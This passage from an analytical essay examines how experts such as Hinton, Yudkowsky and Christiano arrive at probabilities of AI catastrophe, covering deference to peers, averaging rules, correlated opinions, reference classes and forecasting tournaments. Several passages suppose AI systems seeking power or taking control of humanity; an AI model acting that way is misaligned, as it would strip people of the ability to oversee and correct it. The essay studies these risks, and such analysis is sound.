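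so w = 0.10 / 0.45, or about 22 percent. Reporting 10 percent would mean a weight of 11 percent, and reporting 20 percent a weight of 33 percent. If "more than 50 percent" meant 90, an answer of 15 percent would give his own view only 12 percent of the weight.

This equation has the same form as the one for a possibly flawed argument, with other people's average in place of the fallback probability, but the weight means something different. A scientist who thinks the classical argument has a 22 percent chance of being sound has rejected it, while one who gives his own opinion 22 percent of the weight may have found nothing wrong with the argument and simply regard himself as one of four or five equally good judges. If he counts himself as one of ten, the other nine need to average only 11 percent for the combined estimate to be 15 percent. Deference can therefore lower the estimate of someone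 who accepts every premise, which ordinary doubt about the argument can't easily do.

Hinton's deference to other people's opinions still explains only part of the gap between his estimate and Yudkowsky's. If Hinton's own figure is 50 percent, lowering it to 15 percent divides the odds of catastrophe by about 6, while going from Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent to 15 percent divides them by more than 1,100. Before Hinton considers anyone else's opinion, his odds are therefore already lower than Yudkowsky's by a factor of 199, or by a factor of 22 if his own figure is 90 percent.

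In later interviews Hinton put more stress on how little anyone knows. In April 2025 he told CBS that the chance of AI taking control is very likely between 1 and 99 percent, and that nearly all experts agree on this (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). That July an interviewer asked whether he put the risk of catastrophe at about 20 percent in the next 20 years. Hinton said "more or less", again called such numbers gut feelings, and confirmed that he meant a 20 percent chance of everyone dying (Digital Watch, 2025, *Are we creating alien beings?*). The 10 percent per decade he accepted in his 2026 BBC interview amounts to 19 percent over 20 years, which is nearly the same. He also told the BBC that assuming a risk as low as 1 percent would be "very foolish" (NDTV, *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*).

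In October 2026 Hinton repeated his estimate of 10 to 20 percent to The Guardian but said he was not predicting anything. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), reported his comparison with a car that nobody would get into after hearing it had a 10 percent chance of rolling over. If the figure is mainly a warning, the 22 percent weight describes too exactly how he arrived at it. The 2024 answer still shows the direction of the adjustment and that it was large.

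### Impressions and all-things-considered credences

Hinton's figure of "more than 50 percent" is his independent impression, the credence he would hold on his own reading of the evidence before giving any weight to what others believe. His figure of 10 to 20 percent is closer to his all-things-considered credence, which also takes into account other people's opinions and his own fallibility.

The distinction resembles the one between the inside and outside views, but they are not the same. Someone who lowers their estimate because most past predictions of technological disaster failed is taking an outside view without deferring to anyone, so the lower number is still their independent impression. In a 2017 online discussion of deference, one participant proposed separating three stages: the result of a person's own model, that result after allowing for model uncertainty and base rates, and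 the credence they reach after also considering their peers' opinions. It is unclear from Hinton's answer whether his "more than 50 percent" belongs to the first stage or the second.

The same participant reported that people at MIRI often distinguish between what their model implies and what they believe, and that Soares does so a lot. The people who give very high estimates have therefore probably thought about the difference. Either they publish their impressions, or they have considered the opinions of less worried experts and given them little weight.

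### Meeting a peer halfway

In the 2017 blog post *Epistemic modesty*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo sets out a symmetry argument for moving towards someone else's opinion. He considers two people who are equally intelligent, rational and well informed, and who share the same starting assumptions. One believes a claim with 80 percent confidence and the other with 20. At least one of them has missed something, and nothing about either person suggests which one. If they have no time to settle the dispute, Ngo thinks they both have to move to 50 percent.

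The philosopher David Christensen's standard example of disagreement between equals is a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic each work out an equal share, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Each should become much less sure of their own answer. But if one friend says $450, more than the whole bill, the other can reasonably conclude that this friend has slipped, despite their equal records. People in the AI debate often treat each other's estimates as obvious mistakes of this kind. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe looks absurd to Yudkowsky, as 99 percent does to LeCun. But the friends can check their answers against the total printed on the bill, and people in the AI debate have no comparable check.

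Ngo's condition about time also matters, because experts on AI risk have argued for years and know each other's reasons. In the July 2025 interview, the journalist put to Hinton LeCun's argument that present systems lack a model of the world, can't plan, and would turn against people only if somebody designed bad intentions into them. Hinton answered that the systems are improving on all of these points, and that any agent able to set itself subgoals will find that more power helps with most of them. He therefore has a specific reason to think LeCun is wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether that entitles him to give LeCun's opinion less weight, since LeCun has specific reasons to think Hinton is wrong.

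Ngo also found a tension in the symmetry argument. If one peer can move you from near-certainty to 50 percent, the opinions of billions of other people should overwhelm your own, and no rational person could defy a consensus. There is also a regress. If your method of reasoning might be flawed, you could adopt a slightly less confident version of it. But that version might be flawed too, which seems to call for another reduction, and so on until you believe almost nothing.

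Ngo considered keeping the total adjustment small, but a confident peer has to be able to change your estimate a lot. He also considered declaring the method infallible, which nobody can honestly do. He was left hoping for a way of reasoning that can assign a sensible small probability to its own failure, but he didn't know whether one exists. In practice people stop after one adjustment and use their judgement to decide how large it should be.

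### The dispute over modesty

Gregory Lewis had published a longer defence of deference, *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*, a few days before Ngo. He compares people's judgements to readings from imperfect instruments. On this view, your own reading deserves no extra weight just because it is yours, and an average of many readings is usually more accurate than a single one. People with better judgement than yours, such as experts in a field, deserve more weight. Lewis thinks a researcher can still work as if her own unpopular idea were right, because she might discover something, while believing that the experts are probably correct.

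Both men were writing around the time of Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book against this kind of modesty. Yudkowsky argues that experts are reliable only where somebody gains by being right, and that an outsider can often work out whether that is so. His main example is the Bank of Japan, whose policy he believed was losing the country an enormous amount of growth. Its officials did not profit from getting the policy right, and the economists who saw the mistake could not profit from correcting it. He recommends testing your judgement in each area with bets and predictions, and adjusting it where it fails. He thinks people adopt a general rule to be less confident mostly because they are afraid of seeming arrogant.

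Lewis thought the case against modesty required both that groups of experts go badly wrong fairly often and that outsiders can tell when. He doubted that Yudkowsky's record supported the second claim. Yudkowsky had taken the Bank of Japan argument from a recognized authority, another of the book's successes was a medical treatment tried on one person, and a large bet on a maverick described in the book had gone wrong. Lewis added that academic specialists were usually unimpressed by the online rationalist community's answers to questions in their fields, although another participant said this didn't match their experience of physicists. Lewis did credit the community with one big success, AI.

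That exception leaves their dispute fairly open for p(doom). Yudkowsky worried about advanced AI long before most machine learning scientists did, which is a reason to count him among the experts. But worrying early about a danger is weak evidence about whether its probability is 20 percent or 99 percent.

Yudkowsky's test of incentives also gives no clear answer here. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that Hinton's figure coming from a scientist "doesn't make it scientific". He has insisted there is virtually no chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030. Hinton suggested in reply that Nvidia has a commercial interest in fast AI development, as Geo News reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Huang's interest is a good reason to give his opinion less weight. But people whose careers or reputations depend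 on AI being dangerous have an interest too, and nobody on either side has yet lost money or a job because their extinction estimate proved wrong.

### Two ways to average

A person who decides to defer still needs a rule for combining the opinions. The simplest is the arithmetic mean, which adds the probabilities and divides by the number of people. Another common rule is the geometric mean of odds, which Bates used on Carlsmith's model. It multiplies the odds together, takes the root that matches the number of people (the cube root for three), and converts the result back into a probability.

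Suppose three experts put the probability of catastrophe at 99, 10 and 1 percent. The arithmetic mean is 37 percent. The geometric mean of their odds (99, 1/9 and 1/99) is the cube root of 1/9, or 0.48, which converts to a probability of 0.48 / 1.48, or 32 percent. The choice of rule hardly matters here. If the first expert instead says 99.9999 percent, the arithmetic mean is still about 37 percent, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 91 percent.

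| Three opinions | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 99%, 10%, 1% | 37% | 32% |
| 99.9999%, 10%, 1% | 37% | 91% |
| 99%, 10%, 0.0001% | 36% | 2% |

The arithmetic mean barely changes, because the expert's probability has risen by less than one percentage point. But the expert's odds have risen from 99:1 to about 1,000,000:1, which raises the pooled estimate to 91 percent despite the opinion of the other two. An equally extreme optimist can lower it to 2 percent. An expert who said exactly 100 percent would have infinite odds and would outweigh any number of people with ordinary doubts.

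The geometric rule treats every forecaster's stated confidence as justified. A person who says 99.9999 percent is claiming to have evidence about 10,000 times as strong as that of someone who says 99 percent, and the rule gives them the influence that such evidence would deserve. This is correct if they have the evidence, but more often they have left out the chance that their argument is unsound, and the omission gives them more influence. Anyone who pools odds should first ask whether an extreme forecaster could have evidence that strong, or cap the figures at something like 1 and 99 percent.

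The rule is popular because it handles new evidence consistently. Suppose all three experts learn of evidence that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming. Each multiplies their odds by ten, and the geometric pool in the first row rises from 32 to 83 percent, the same result as applying the evidence directly to the pooled figure. The arithmetic mean resists exaggeration, but its result depends on the order of these steps. If the experts update first, their new average is 54 percent, but applying the same evidence to the old average of 37 percent gives 85 percent.

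The weight implied by Hinton's answer also depends on the averaging rule. If he moves from 50 to 15 percent because others say 5, and he uses the geometric mean of the odds, he gives his own view about 41 percent of the weight. That is nearly twice the weight it gets if he averages probabilities.

### Whose opinions to include

The choice of whose estimates to combine often matters more than the rule for combining them. Hinton's estimate is 50 percent, Yudkowsky's is 99.5 percent, and Bengio's and Christiano's are 20 percent each. LeCun gives no number, so his is assumed to be 1 percent. The arithmetic mean of the five is 38 percent, and the geometric mean of odds gives 40 percent. Without Yudkowsky, the results fall to 23 and 14 percent, much closer to the estimate Hinton reports after weighing other people's opinions. All these results are only rough because the estimates are of different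 events.

Hinton's remarks suggest that he gives the most pessimistic people little weight. At METR he mentioned people who think the risk is lower but not those who think it is higher. His statement that nearly all experts place the risk between 1 and 99 percent leaves out Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. At the Vienna press event he called people who put the risk at 99 percent prophets of doom and himself reasonable, according to news.at. He may be right to exclude them, but then his deference depends on his own judgement of who is reasonable, which depends partly on how convincing he finds their arguments.

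It is also unclear which expertise is relevant. Hinton knows far more than most people about how neural networks learn, but predicting whether governments would respond to a warning, or whether an AI could overpower an army, requires other knowledge, and nobody has a track record on the whole question.

Even a fair average of specialists can mislead, because people choose their field partly by what they already believe. Suppose 1,000 people study the classical argument. A hundred of them conclude that catastrophe is 80 percent likely and the other 900 that it is 5 percent likely, so the average is 12.5 percent. If half of the first group but only 2 percent of the second go into AI safety, the field will consist of 50 people at 80 percent and 18 at 5 percent. Without anyone changing their mind, the average within the field will be about 60 percent.

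Selection can also lower an average estimate. Worried people may refuse to join AI companies or may resign, as Coxon did from Anthropic, leaving a staff that is less worried on average. Ngo thought that standard statistics could in theory correct for such filters. That would require knowing the opinions of people who considered the argument and walked away, who rarely write them down.

Social pressure distorts the sample further. Sempere observed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers live, often become more worried, and he suspected that pressure from their new friends was a large part of the reason. A defender of the high estimates agreed that some pressure exists but thought the wider culture exerts more in the other direction, because machines killing everyone sounds like science fiction and is hard to take seriously. Both effects are plausible,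 but nobody has measured either well enough to correct an average for it.

### Opinions copied from one another

Averaging people's estimates cancels out their errors when those errors are independent, but not when people learned their opinions from one another. In November 2026 Hinton said that he had been going to Christiano's talks in Toronto, where Christiano suggested that an AI takeover could happen within 18 months. Hinton called this terrifying and planned to pass the message on to a group of government leaders that Friday. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026), Christiano had described takeover as roughly a coin flip if AI laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. In September he had put the probability of catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15 percent. An official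 who heard both men would not be hearing two independent forecasts.

The loss can be calculated in a simple case. If n people are equally accurate and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r, their average is as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent people. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reported that Hinton had joined 400 scientists calling for a global body to contain AI. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, their 400 opinions would be worth about two independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, but these scientists read the same arguments and watch the same systems, so it is surely well above zero.

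Deference makes people's estimates even less independent, as Lewis acknowledged with an example. Adam believes something with 80 percent confidence, while Beatrice and Charlie each have an impression of 40 percent. The average of the three impressions is 53 percent. But Beatrice talks to Adam first, moves halfway to his view and reports 60. Charlie then averages Adam's 80, Beatrice's 60 and his own 40 and gets 60 percent, which counts Adam's opinion one and a half times.

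For this reason Lewis recommends telling other people your independent impression and keeping your all-things-considered credence for your own decisions. Another participant preferred that people state both. Hinton stated both at METR, but the press mostly repeats his all-things-considered estimate of 10 to 20 percent. A reader who starts at 5 percent and averages that with 15, the midpoint of Hinton's range, ends at 10 percent. Averaging with his independent impression instead would take the reader to at least 27 percent.

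Deference could in principle keep a whole field's public estimates low. Suppose every scientist privately reads the evidence as a 50 percent risk but believes that colleagues put it at 10 percent. If each gives colleagues' views three quarters of the weight, they all report 20 percent. After hearing one another's reports, they revise to 27.5 percent, then to 33, and don't pass 40 until the fifth round of reports. If they deferred completely, they would keep reporting 10 percent.

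The participant who reported an unpublished simulation of a crowd guessing a cow's weight found a similar conflict. Each simulated person combined their own observation with the average of earlier guesses. Individual guesses were most accurate when people gave the crowd about 78 percent of the weight, coincidentally the same share that Hinton gives others in the example above. But the more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight.

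There is no evidence that machine learning scientists are in this position, and several of the moderate estimates did not come from deference. Alexander considered deferring but made no adjustment, and most of Carlsmith's reasons were about AI and institutions. Of these estimators, only Hinton has said that his private figure is several times his public one.

### Deferring at a discount

Deference can also raise an estimate. In the discussion of Sempere's essay, an employee of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity, said they reached about 5 percent for this century by partly deferring "at a discount" to very worried people who know a great deal about AI. The commenter finds their arguments persuasive and arrives at a lower but still middling probability, then reduces everything again because of worries like Sempere's about social pressure and how the arguments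 developed.

The second reduction must be large. If the middling probability were 30 percent and the commenter thought a sceptic's figure would be 1 percent, they would have to give the worried side only 14 percent of the weight to reach 5 percent. The commenter may also have counted some of that doubt twice, first by discounting the arguments as they read them, out of concern that the community was persuasive but one-sided, and then by applying the same concern to the total.

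The commenter noticed that discounting gives worried experts a reason to exaggerate, since a higher starting figure would leave readers closer to what the experts believe. Another participant accepted that this incentive could exist but saw no sign of anyone acting on it. The strength of the incentive depends on how readers average. If they use the arithmetic mean, as in the table above, an expert gains almost nothing by going from 99 to 99.9999 percent, but if they average odds, that expert's estimate would dominate the result.

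Another objection was that 5 percent is a suspiciously common estimate. The factors are uncertain by orders of magnitude, so one might expect sceptics' estimates to vary between 1 in 20, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, yet hardly anyone gives the smaller figures. The objector suspected that people say 5 percent when they mean that they can't rule catastrophe out. The commenter never said how large the discount was, so it is impossible to tell whether 5 percent came from weighing opinions or was just the smallest number that still sounded serious.

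## How likely catastrophe is if the argument fails

Anyone who doubts the classical argument still has to judge how likely superintelligence is to cause catastrophe if the argument fails, because doubt can't lower their estimate below that fallback probability. Some people set the fallback low because no technology has ever destroyed humanity, while others set it high because more intelligent species have tended to replace less intelligent ones. One can also start from a default, such as assuming, until someone demonstrates a danger, that humanity will survive.

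### Past inventions and failed predictions of doom

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to an essay by the economist Tyler Cowen, Scott Alexander counts roughly a hundred major inventions since agriculture. None killed everyone, so the base rate looks like 0 percent. Alexander offers the count to show how easily people can produce such counts, and he doesn't accept it as an estimate for AI.

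A record of 0 catastrophes in 100 inventions is consistent with a small risk from each one. If each invention had carried a 3 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had about a 5 percent chance of surviving all hundred (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so the record is good evidence against a risk that high. A risk of 0.1 percent per invention would have left a 90 percent chance of survival, so the record can't rule it out. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard method for small counts, adds one imaginary catastrophe and one imaginary survival to the data, which gives an estimated risk of 1 in 102, or about 1 percent, per invention.

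The calculation assumes that superintelligence belongs in the same class as the other inventions. Ploughs and printing presses have no goals and do nothing unless people use them, while the classical argument is about a machine that pursues goals of its own. Nuclear weapons are more comparable in destructive power, but they are a single case, and people have had them for less than a century.

Failed predictions of doom are another source of low estimates. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) traces popular fears that technology would end civilization to the aftermath of the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told parliament that the next great war would wipe out European civilization. The Second World War killed about 7 percent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets.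 Later generations feared nuclear explosions, worldwide fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and a planet too hot for human life. Including Baldwin's, none of these eight predictions of civilization's end has come true so far, and Laplace's rule therefore gives a ninth a 10 percent chance of coming true.

Five of the eight are poor tests, however. Three describe the effects of a large nuclear war, which has never happened. Global warming is still under way. Pollution fell partly because wealthy countries made industry clean up its waste in the 1970s, so the warnings may have helped prevent the outcome they described. Removing these five leaves three failed predictions, for which the rule gives 20 percent. The figure rises because three cases are very little evidence. Most of the predictions were also about the collapse of civilization, which is much less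 severe than extinction. Palladium acknowledges that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately from the general pattern.

A longer list would not necessarily be better. In *The Doomers Were Right*, algon33 notes that LeCun has compared fears about AI to fears about coffee. Opponents of coffee houses worried about social order, so their mistake is hardly evidence about extinction. One could also list dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded petrol.

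All these records have the observation-selection problem that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider's safety case, since every historian belongs to a species that has survived. If a million inhabited planets each faced a 0.1 percent risk of extinction from every major invention, about 905,000 would still have inhabitants after a hundred inventions. If the risk were 5 percent, about 5,900 would. In both cases, the surviving historians would find no extinctions in their own planet's record. Philosophers disagree about whether a historian may still treat being alive as evidence for the lower risk, on the grounds that many more historians would be alive if it were true.

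Evidence from disasters that leave survivors doesn't have this problem. If inventions often came close to killing everyone, some would probably have killed half of humanity, and none has. This is evidence of safety, but only from dangers that would also cause smaller disasters. If Soares is right that a survivable AI disaster is unlikely to come first, the absence of smaller disasters is less reassuring.

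Past safety may also have depended on luck. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* describes how, during the Manhattan Project, the physicist Richard Feynman noticed that laboratories were storing too much uranium too close together. He prevented an accident, but even if one had happened, the chain reaction could not have spread through the atmosphere. The post argues that people have been similarly lucky with AI, because none of its new abilities so far has been able to amplify itself rapidly.

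### Successor species and conquered societies

Alexander counters his own count of inventions with a count of species. He says that about a dozen times a species has given rise to a more intelligent successor, as when *Homo habilis* gave rise to *Homo erectus*, and that each time the successor wiped out its predecessor. This suggests a base rate of about 100 percent, which Laplace's rule reduces to 13 in 14, or 93 percent.

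Unlike the inventions, these cases involve a contest between two intelligent kinds of being. In other ways they are weak evidence. The dozen species belong to one family tree, so they aren't a dozen independent trials. Some probably evolved into their successors instead of being wiped out by them, and modern humans interbred with Neanderthals. The count also leaves out any cleverer species that died out early while its less intelligent relatives lived on. No earlier species designed its successor or had any say in its goals, whereas AI developers have at least some influence over what they build.

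Contact between human societies provides more cases, though they don't all support the same conclusion. In a discussion under Yudkowsky's 2010 post *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, one participant called past contacts the obvious guide to a future meeting with aliens, but didn't count any cases. Another, who didn't count any either, replied that people could just as well observe that contacts become more peaceful as technology advances, and extrapolate to extremely peaceful aliens.

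A count would depend heavily on what it treats as a catastrophe. European colonization killed a large share of the people of the Americas, mostly through disease, but many of those peoples have living descendants. Japan and Ethiopia kept their independence in the nineteenth century despite facing better-armed powers. Complete extermination was much rarer than loss of power, so a p(doom) that includes permanent loss of power should have a higher fallback than one that counts only extinction. But conquerors usually wanted workers, taxpayers or trading partners, which a superintelligence might not need.

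Someone who finds both kinds of history relevant can take a weighted average. If the risk is 1 percent based on the inventions and 93 percent based on the successor species, giving the inventions 90 percent of the weight makes the fallback about 10 percent. Equal weights make it 47 percent. The result depends almost entirely on the weights, which can't be determined by counting past cases.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on choosing a reference class

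Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson have been arguing about how to choose past cases since at least 2005, when they debated on a mailing list whether an outside view could predict when AI would arrive. Hanson suggested collecting past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and checking how many came true. In the thread, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) objected that anyone who invents a class of past cases after posing the question already has a good idea of the answer it will produce. He asked why Hanson had not chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. He thought an outside view was possible only when people can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried nearly the same thing.

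Hanson (2005) replied that this standard was too strict. He argued that people are so bad at inside-view forecasting that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, just as simple linear formulas often predict better than sophisticated human intuition. He agreed that choosing data for the answer it gives causes bias, but did not think this was a reason to give up on the method.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, quotes Hanson's list of four sudden accelerations in growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. By Hanson's figures, the number of farmers doubled about every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson inferred that another acceleration might be due within a century, after which the economy would double every week to a month.

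Yudkowsky did not trust a trend of this kind unless someone could explain what caused the earlier accelerations and whether the same causes were still at work. He thought the right method depended on the problem. Engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before anyone has flown one because they can predict each part precisely. For homework, past results are a better guide than plans. Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days early but finished it one day early, which matched what they said about similar tasks in the past. Yudkowsky thought neither method works if the underlying causes change. In that case he recommended what he called the weak inside view, which means thinking through the causes and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions where the evidence is lopsided.

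His example is Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power. Human engineers produce that growth, so he would expect it to speed up if their minds ran a million times faster, but he would not say by how much. This method suits new situations because it requires so little precision. For the same reason, it is hard to see how it could support an estimate as exact as 99.5 percent. It might show that a misaligned superintelligence would probably win, but putting the chance of survival at 1 in 200 also requires a quantitative claim about how strongly the evidence favors one side.

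Hanson answered that people understand everything new through concepts they developed for older things, and should ask how well they have tested those concepts. Thousands of researchers had spent decades applying the economics of growth to different cases, while Yudkowsky was relying on concepts he had mostly worked out himself. Yudkowsky replied that grouping farming, industry and self-improving AI together already assumes a theory about what makes them alike. I think Hanson was right that tested concepts deserve more trust, but economists had tested theirs only on human economies.

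Hanson did allow for error in his own method. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if his series of accelerations didn't continue, Hanson gave that a 25 to 50 percent chance. Their largest disagreement was about whether a single AI could go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of this below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. If Hanson is right, an important part of the classical argument fails, but an economy that doubles every few weeks could still be very hard for people to control.

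In his 2010 post, Yudkowsky called the exchange of rival classes "reference class tennis". If he had to play, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that people who expect the future to resemble the past will be far too conservative. He also said that any outcome would seem to confirm somebody's choice. People would liken AI to the origin of life if there were a sudden takeover, and to farming if there were a broad economic acceleration. *Inside/Outside View* describes a similar deadlock over the internet, which one person might compare to agriculture and another to television.

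Yudkowsky complained that people use the phrase "outside view" to end a discussion. Hanson objected that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length, and that calling a type of argument weak is different from refusing to hear it. A later review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, compared their predictions about developments before superintelligence and concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better. This modestly supports his way of forecasting the pace of AI, but none of those predictions tested whether superintelligence would be catastrophic.

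In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Kokotajlo proposes that people stop using the phrase. He lists methods he has heard people call by that name, including counting similar cases, extrapolating trends, averaging several models, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to a crowd and distrusting anything that sounds weird. Research on forecasting supports the first, and he thinks the others benefit from its good reputation. He guessed that only about a fifth of the people who say "outside view" are using a reference class. He also distinguishes reference classes from analogies, which may rest on few cases and looser similarities. By that standard, Hanson's four accelerations and Alexander's dozen species are both analogies.

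One reviewer of the post replied that people misuse "truth" and "entropy" too, and that asking what someone means would be enough. Another commenter still found it useful to distinguish between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Either way, Kokotajlo's advice helps with the fallback estimate. Someone who says the outside view puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent might have counted a hundred inventions or might simply find the idea strange, and others can check the estimate only if it comes from a count.

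### Defaults and the safe uncertainty fallacy

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the essay Alexander was answering, Cowen (2023) rejects attempts to forecast AI's long-term effects. He observes that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to, and he recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also suspects that long discussion makes people too pessimistic, because it is much easier to describe how something might be destroyed than how a complicated society might adapt.

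Alexander calls it the "safe uncertainty fallacy" to argue that because nobody can know what will happen, it will be fine. He asks readers to imagine astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would conclude that it was harmless just because they didn't know what to expect. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill everyone, wouldn't make the danger 1 percent, because the items need not be equally likely or equally specific.

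The same problem affects Cowen's claim that every scenario is unlikely. If there are a hundred equally likely futures and humanity dies in thirty of them, the chance of extinction is 30 percent, even though each future has a probability of only 1 percent. *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* adds that people can predict a technology's immediate effects even if they don't know its distant ones. For example, an engineer can warn that a reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society.

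Cowen's position is more careful than the fallacy. He expects large disruptions, supports work on alignment and has funded some of it. He favors going ahead partly because he thinks the long period of stability that Americans have enjoyed is ending anyway, so stopping AI wouldn't avoid radical uncertainty, and AI might help with other dangers. This could be a good reason to continue even if the risk were substantial, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is. Alexander's fairest complaint is that "distant possibility" could mean 1 percent or 33 percent, which was Alexander's own estimate at the time.

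The episode description in Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, puts the burden of proof on the people who are worried, who "need to make a more convincing case". This amounts to assuming that catastrophe has a probability near zero if their argument fails. Alexander compares this default to doctors' statements early in the COVID pandemic that there was no evidence the virus spread between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, so the lack of evidence was little reason to think that it didn't spread this way.

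The opposite default is to expect ruin until someone proves that AI is safe, which amounts to a fallback probability near 100 percent. This makes the mistake Cowen is accused of, but in the other direction, by moving from "we cannot know" to "it will go badly". Not knowing what the aliens on the starship want is no reason to be sure that they want to kill everyone, and not knowing an AI's goals doesn't show that those goals are deadly. To fill this gap, the classical argument adds the claim that most goals would lead a superintelligence to take resources people need. But training doesn't pick goals at random, so the share of possible goals that are deadly isn't the probability that developers will produce an AI with one.

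Demanding proof of safety can still be a sensible rule for deciding what to build. Drug regulators require evidence before approving a medicine, and they don't have to believe that most new medicines would kill the patient. The right burden of proof depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so it can't replace an estimate of how likely catastrophe is if the argument fails.

Alexander suggests 50 percent for someone who knows nothing about a statement, and says that any other figure needs a specific argument. This default also has a problem, because it depends on how a person words the question. Someone who knew nothing could put 50 percent each on extinction, on survival without power and on a flourishing future, which adds up to 150 percent. Splitting 100 percent equally among the three would give extinction 33 percent. People also know a good deal about AI, companies and governments,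 so few of them start from complete ignorance.

### Different failures leave different dangers

The classical argument could fail at several points, and some failures would make the future much safer than others. The fallback is therefore an average of the chance of catastrophe under each failure, weighted by that failure's share of all the ways the argument could fail. The numbers in the table are invented, and all are conditional on someone building superintelligence. A failure that fits more than one row belongs in the first row it fits.

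| How the argument fails | Share of failures | Chance of catastrophe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reliably gives AI the goals its developers intend | 50% | 5% | 2.5 points |
| AI improves gradually, and no system can suddenly overpower humanity | 30% | 30% | 9 points |
| The argument is wrong about why AI would seek power, but AI seeks it anyway | 20% | 70% | 14 points |
| **Fallback** | | | **25.5%** |

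Even if training works, the deliberate misuse that Bengio described remains possible. If progress is gradual, people would have time to correct mistakes, but they might also hand over more and more decisions to systems with the wrong goals until they could no longer take back control. The theory could also be wrong in a way that barely reduces the danger, as in the last row. For example, most goals might give an AI no reason to gather resources, but companies might train their systems to compete for money and influence.

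How someone divides the argument's possible failures among the rows can affect their overall estimate as much as how far they trust the argument. Suppose two people both give the argument a 30 percent chance of being sound, put catastrophe at 99 percent if it is, and agree on the danger in each row. The first divides the failures 80, 15 and 5 percent, which gives a 12 percent chance of catastrophe if the argument fails and 38 percent overall. The second divides them 10, 20 and 70 percent, which gives about 56 percent if the argument fails and 69 percent overall.

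This also explains part of the disagreement over reference classes. Past inventions are a reasonable comparison for an AI that reliably does what its developers intend, since such an AI is a powerful tool, but an AI that seeks power for a reason nobody anticipated has more in common with a rival species. Someone who uses the same reference class for every case assumes that the argument can fail in only one way.

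The table can't produce a fallback above 70 percent or below 5 percent, whatever shares the rows are given. Yudkowsky's estimate needs a much higher fallback, and to defend it he would have to argue that even the cases in the first two rows usually end in catastrophe. Someone with a fallback of 1 percent would have to explain why misuse of an obedient superintelligence is so unlikely to end in catastrophe.

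Evidence about a specific flaw in the argument lets us use an estimate for that flaw instead of the average. If experiments showed that training reliably works on superhuman systems, the chance of catastrophe in this example would fall to 5 percent. If they showed only that progress will be gradual, training might still succeed or fail, and the chance would be between 5 and 30 percent.

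## What surveys and forecasting studies show

Hinton, Soares, Carlsmith and Alexander have explained how they reached their estimates, but four explanations aren't enough to show why experts in general disagree. Surveys and forecasting studies cover many more people, usually in less detail. One of them also lets us compare how accurate more and less worried forecasters have been so far.

### The 2022 tournament

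From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for the median superforecaster. For a wider category of AI catastrophe, the medians were 12 percent for experts and 2.13 percent for superforecasters. Experts were more worried than superforecasters about every threat to humanity's survival, but the difference was largest for AI.

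Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. If the two groups had treated each other as equals and averaged their medians for AI extinction, both would have ended near 1.7 percent. Hinton's kind of deference was therefore uncommon between them.

In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Scott Alexander suspected a simpler cause. He wrote that many participants had probably never seen the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions.

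### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The institute's next study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), gave participants that time. In April and May 2023, it brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of the concerned group. The participants debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarize each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

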